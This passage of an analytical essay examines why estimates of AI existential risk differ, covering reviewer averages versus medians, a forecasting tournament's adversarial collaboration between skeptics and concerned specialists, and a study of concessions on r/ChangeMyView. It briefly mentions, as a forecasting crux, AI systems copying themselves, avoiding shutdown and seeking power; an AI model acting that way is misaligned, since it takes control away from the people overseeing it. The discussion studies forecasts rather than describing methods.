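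The overall estimates of Carlsmith's 12 reviewers are lopsided in the same way, with an average of about 17 percent and a median of about 3 percent. Someone deciding how much to spend on prevention would normally use the average, since it gives the rare high-risk cases their full weight, while the median is more useful for judging whether the risk is probably high or low. So two people with the same information could report different figures, one 17 percent and the other 3 percent.

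The low median also depends on the steps varying independently. If the three steps in the small example were either all 0.9 or all 0.1, the risk would be either 73 percent or 0.1 percent, and the average would rise to about 36 percent. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's consistently high answers suggest that a person's estimates for different steps do move together to some extent. Bates acknowledges that his results hold only under quite specific assumptions about the structure of the problem. Two people who carry the same ranges through an argument will still reach different answers if they disagree about how the steps are related.

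In the same survey, non-experts thought humanity had about an even chance of being able to contain or correct a misbehaving AI system, while experts thought it had a one in four chance. The two groups answered the other questions similarly, and this lemma accounted for almost all of the difference between their overall estimates.

### Forecasters who tried to find the source of their disagreement

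In the summer of 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which specialists and generalist forecasters estimated the chances of various threats to humanity. The two groups disagreed widely and mostly failed to persuade each other. A later analysis found that the people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future. They also overestimated how worried other people were.

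In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the institute's attempt to find out why. In April and May 2023 they brought together 11 skeptics of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 specialists who were concerned about it. Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, made forecasts and talked online and by video. The typical skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical concerned participant spent 31.

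| Median probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% |

The absolute gap fell by a fifth, but the concerned group's odds were still about 200 times the skeptics'. Many participants did not attribute their changes to the project's arguments. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so lack of understanding does not seem to be the main reason for the remaining gap.

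The groups also looked for cruxes, questions with answers due by 2030 that would change their views the most. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer to one of the top questions would close about 5 percent of the gap on average, or 1.2 points out of 22.7 for a typical pair of participants. If other questions each closed 5 percent of the remaining gap, halving it would take about 14 of them. The researchers did not know how much the questions overlapped, so the number could be larger.

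One reason is that the two groups were unsure about different things. The concerned group's best questions were mostly about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. The skeptics' best questions were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. An answer that changed one group's views would often leave the other's unchanged.

The groups agreed on some claims that might seem crucial. The skeptics gave a 90 percent chance, and the concerned group 88 percent, that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. For a wider set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, the skeptics gave 30 percent and the concerned group 40 percent. But their median dates for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future were 405 years apart. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would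 develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

These are large disagreements over lemmas. But Rosenberg and colleagues also found differences that are harder to list as premises. The skeptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often driven others extinct. The concerned group also put more trust in multi-step theoretical arguments.

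One reader objected to that last description because the skeptics' summary of the concerned group's view left out the first point in the group's own summary, that avoiding extinction "requires many things to go right". Soares had the same dispute with Carlsmith. If survival requires a long chain of events, distrust of long chains also counts against the skeptics' view.

Lohn (2026) suggests in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that some of the gap may come from what people mean by their numbers. Suppose someone gives the evidence for catastrophe a weight of 0.001, the evidence against it 0.003, and ignorance the remaining 0.996. If they report only the weight of the evidence for catastrophe, they will say 0.1 percent. If they compare the evidence on both sides and leave out ignorance, they will say 25 percent. These match the two groups' starting estimates, whether by coincidence or design. This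 difference in meaning seems unlikely to explain most of the disagreement, though, because superforecasters are used to giving probabilities and the groups had eight weeks to notice a misunderstanding.

People in adversarial collaborations often finish without agreeing. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had worked with their opponents. When asked whether either side had changed its beliefs, about 34 percent reported a change, 24 percent reported none and 41 percent gave a more complicated answer. Scholars rarely abandoned their original theory.

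According to the You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a September 2025 follow-up on the near-term forecasts found that both groups in the 2022 tournament had greatly underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had put the chance of the advances that occurred on AI tests at only 9.7 percent. This is a reason to distrust both groups' timelines, but it does less to settle their dispute than a result that only one group had expected.

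### Conceding a point on Reddit

Freeborn and colleagues advise settling background assumptions first. They looked for support for this advice in 3,051 discussions, with more than 293,000 comments, on r/ChangeMyView, where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. Users mark a reply that changes their view with a symbol called a delta.

A language model read part of each discussion and predicted whether it would end with a delta. A separate language-model process labeled the strategies in each reply. The researchers then tested whether the labels improved the predictions. A positive coefficient in the table means that a strategy was associated with more changes of mind, and a negative one with fewer.

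| Strategy | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Conceding or compromising | +0.86 |
| Building empathy | +0.39 |
| Using logic and evidence | −0.16 |
| Challenging assumptions | −0.37 |
| Deflecting | −0.48 |

The other five strategies, which included emotional appeals and claims of expertise, had no statistically significant effect.

In one discussion, the original poster argued that a well-paid but unpleasant job is better than an enjoyable one that pays less. One reply, which failed to persuade the poster, began by saying that they had not properly counted happiness. Another, which did persuade them, began by agreeing that more money helps up to a point, then argued that beyond that point enjoying the work matters more. The second writer accepted one lemma and disputed another, so the poster could change their mind and still believe that money matters.

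This pattern fits the three-claim model in which people settle a middle step before weighing the evidence, but it also fits other explanations. People who concede may be more polite, write longer and more careful replies, or choose topics on which minds change easily. Freeborn and colleagues had not yet controlled for length or topic. They had also checked only 200 replies by hand, so the labels are uncertain. The label for logic and evidence may cover replies that merely mention evidence, so its negative coefficient is a poor reason to stop using evidence.

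The researchers also suggest that concessions matter most when the chance of persuasion is neither very high nor very low. They infer this from a model in which a strategy's effect can change with the predicted chance of a delta. But in that model, the effect on the log-odds can only rise or fall steadily as the chance increases, so the model could not have shown a peak in the middle.

A delta also records only that someone's view changed, not how far apart the two people were before or after, or which lemma made the difference. To find out whether a concession reduces disagreement over a conclusion, researchers would have to assign concessions at random and ask both people for their credences in each lemma and in the conclusion, before and after they talk.
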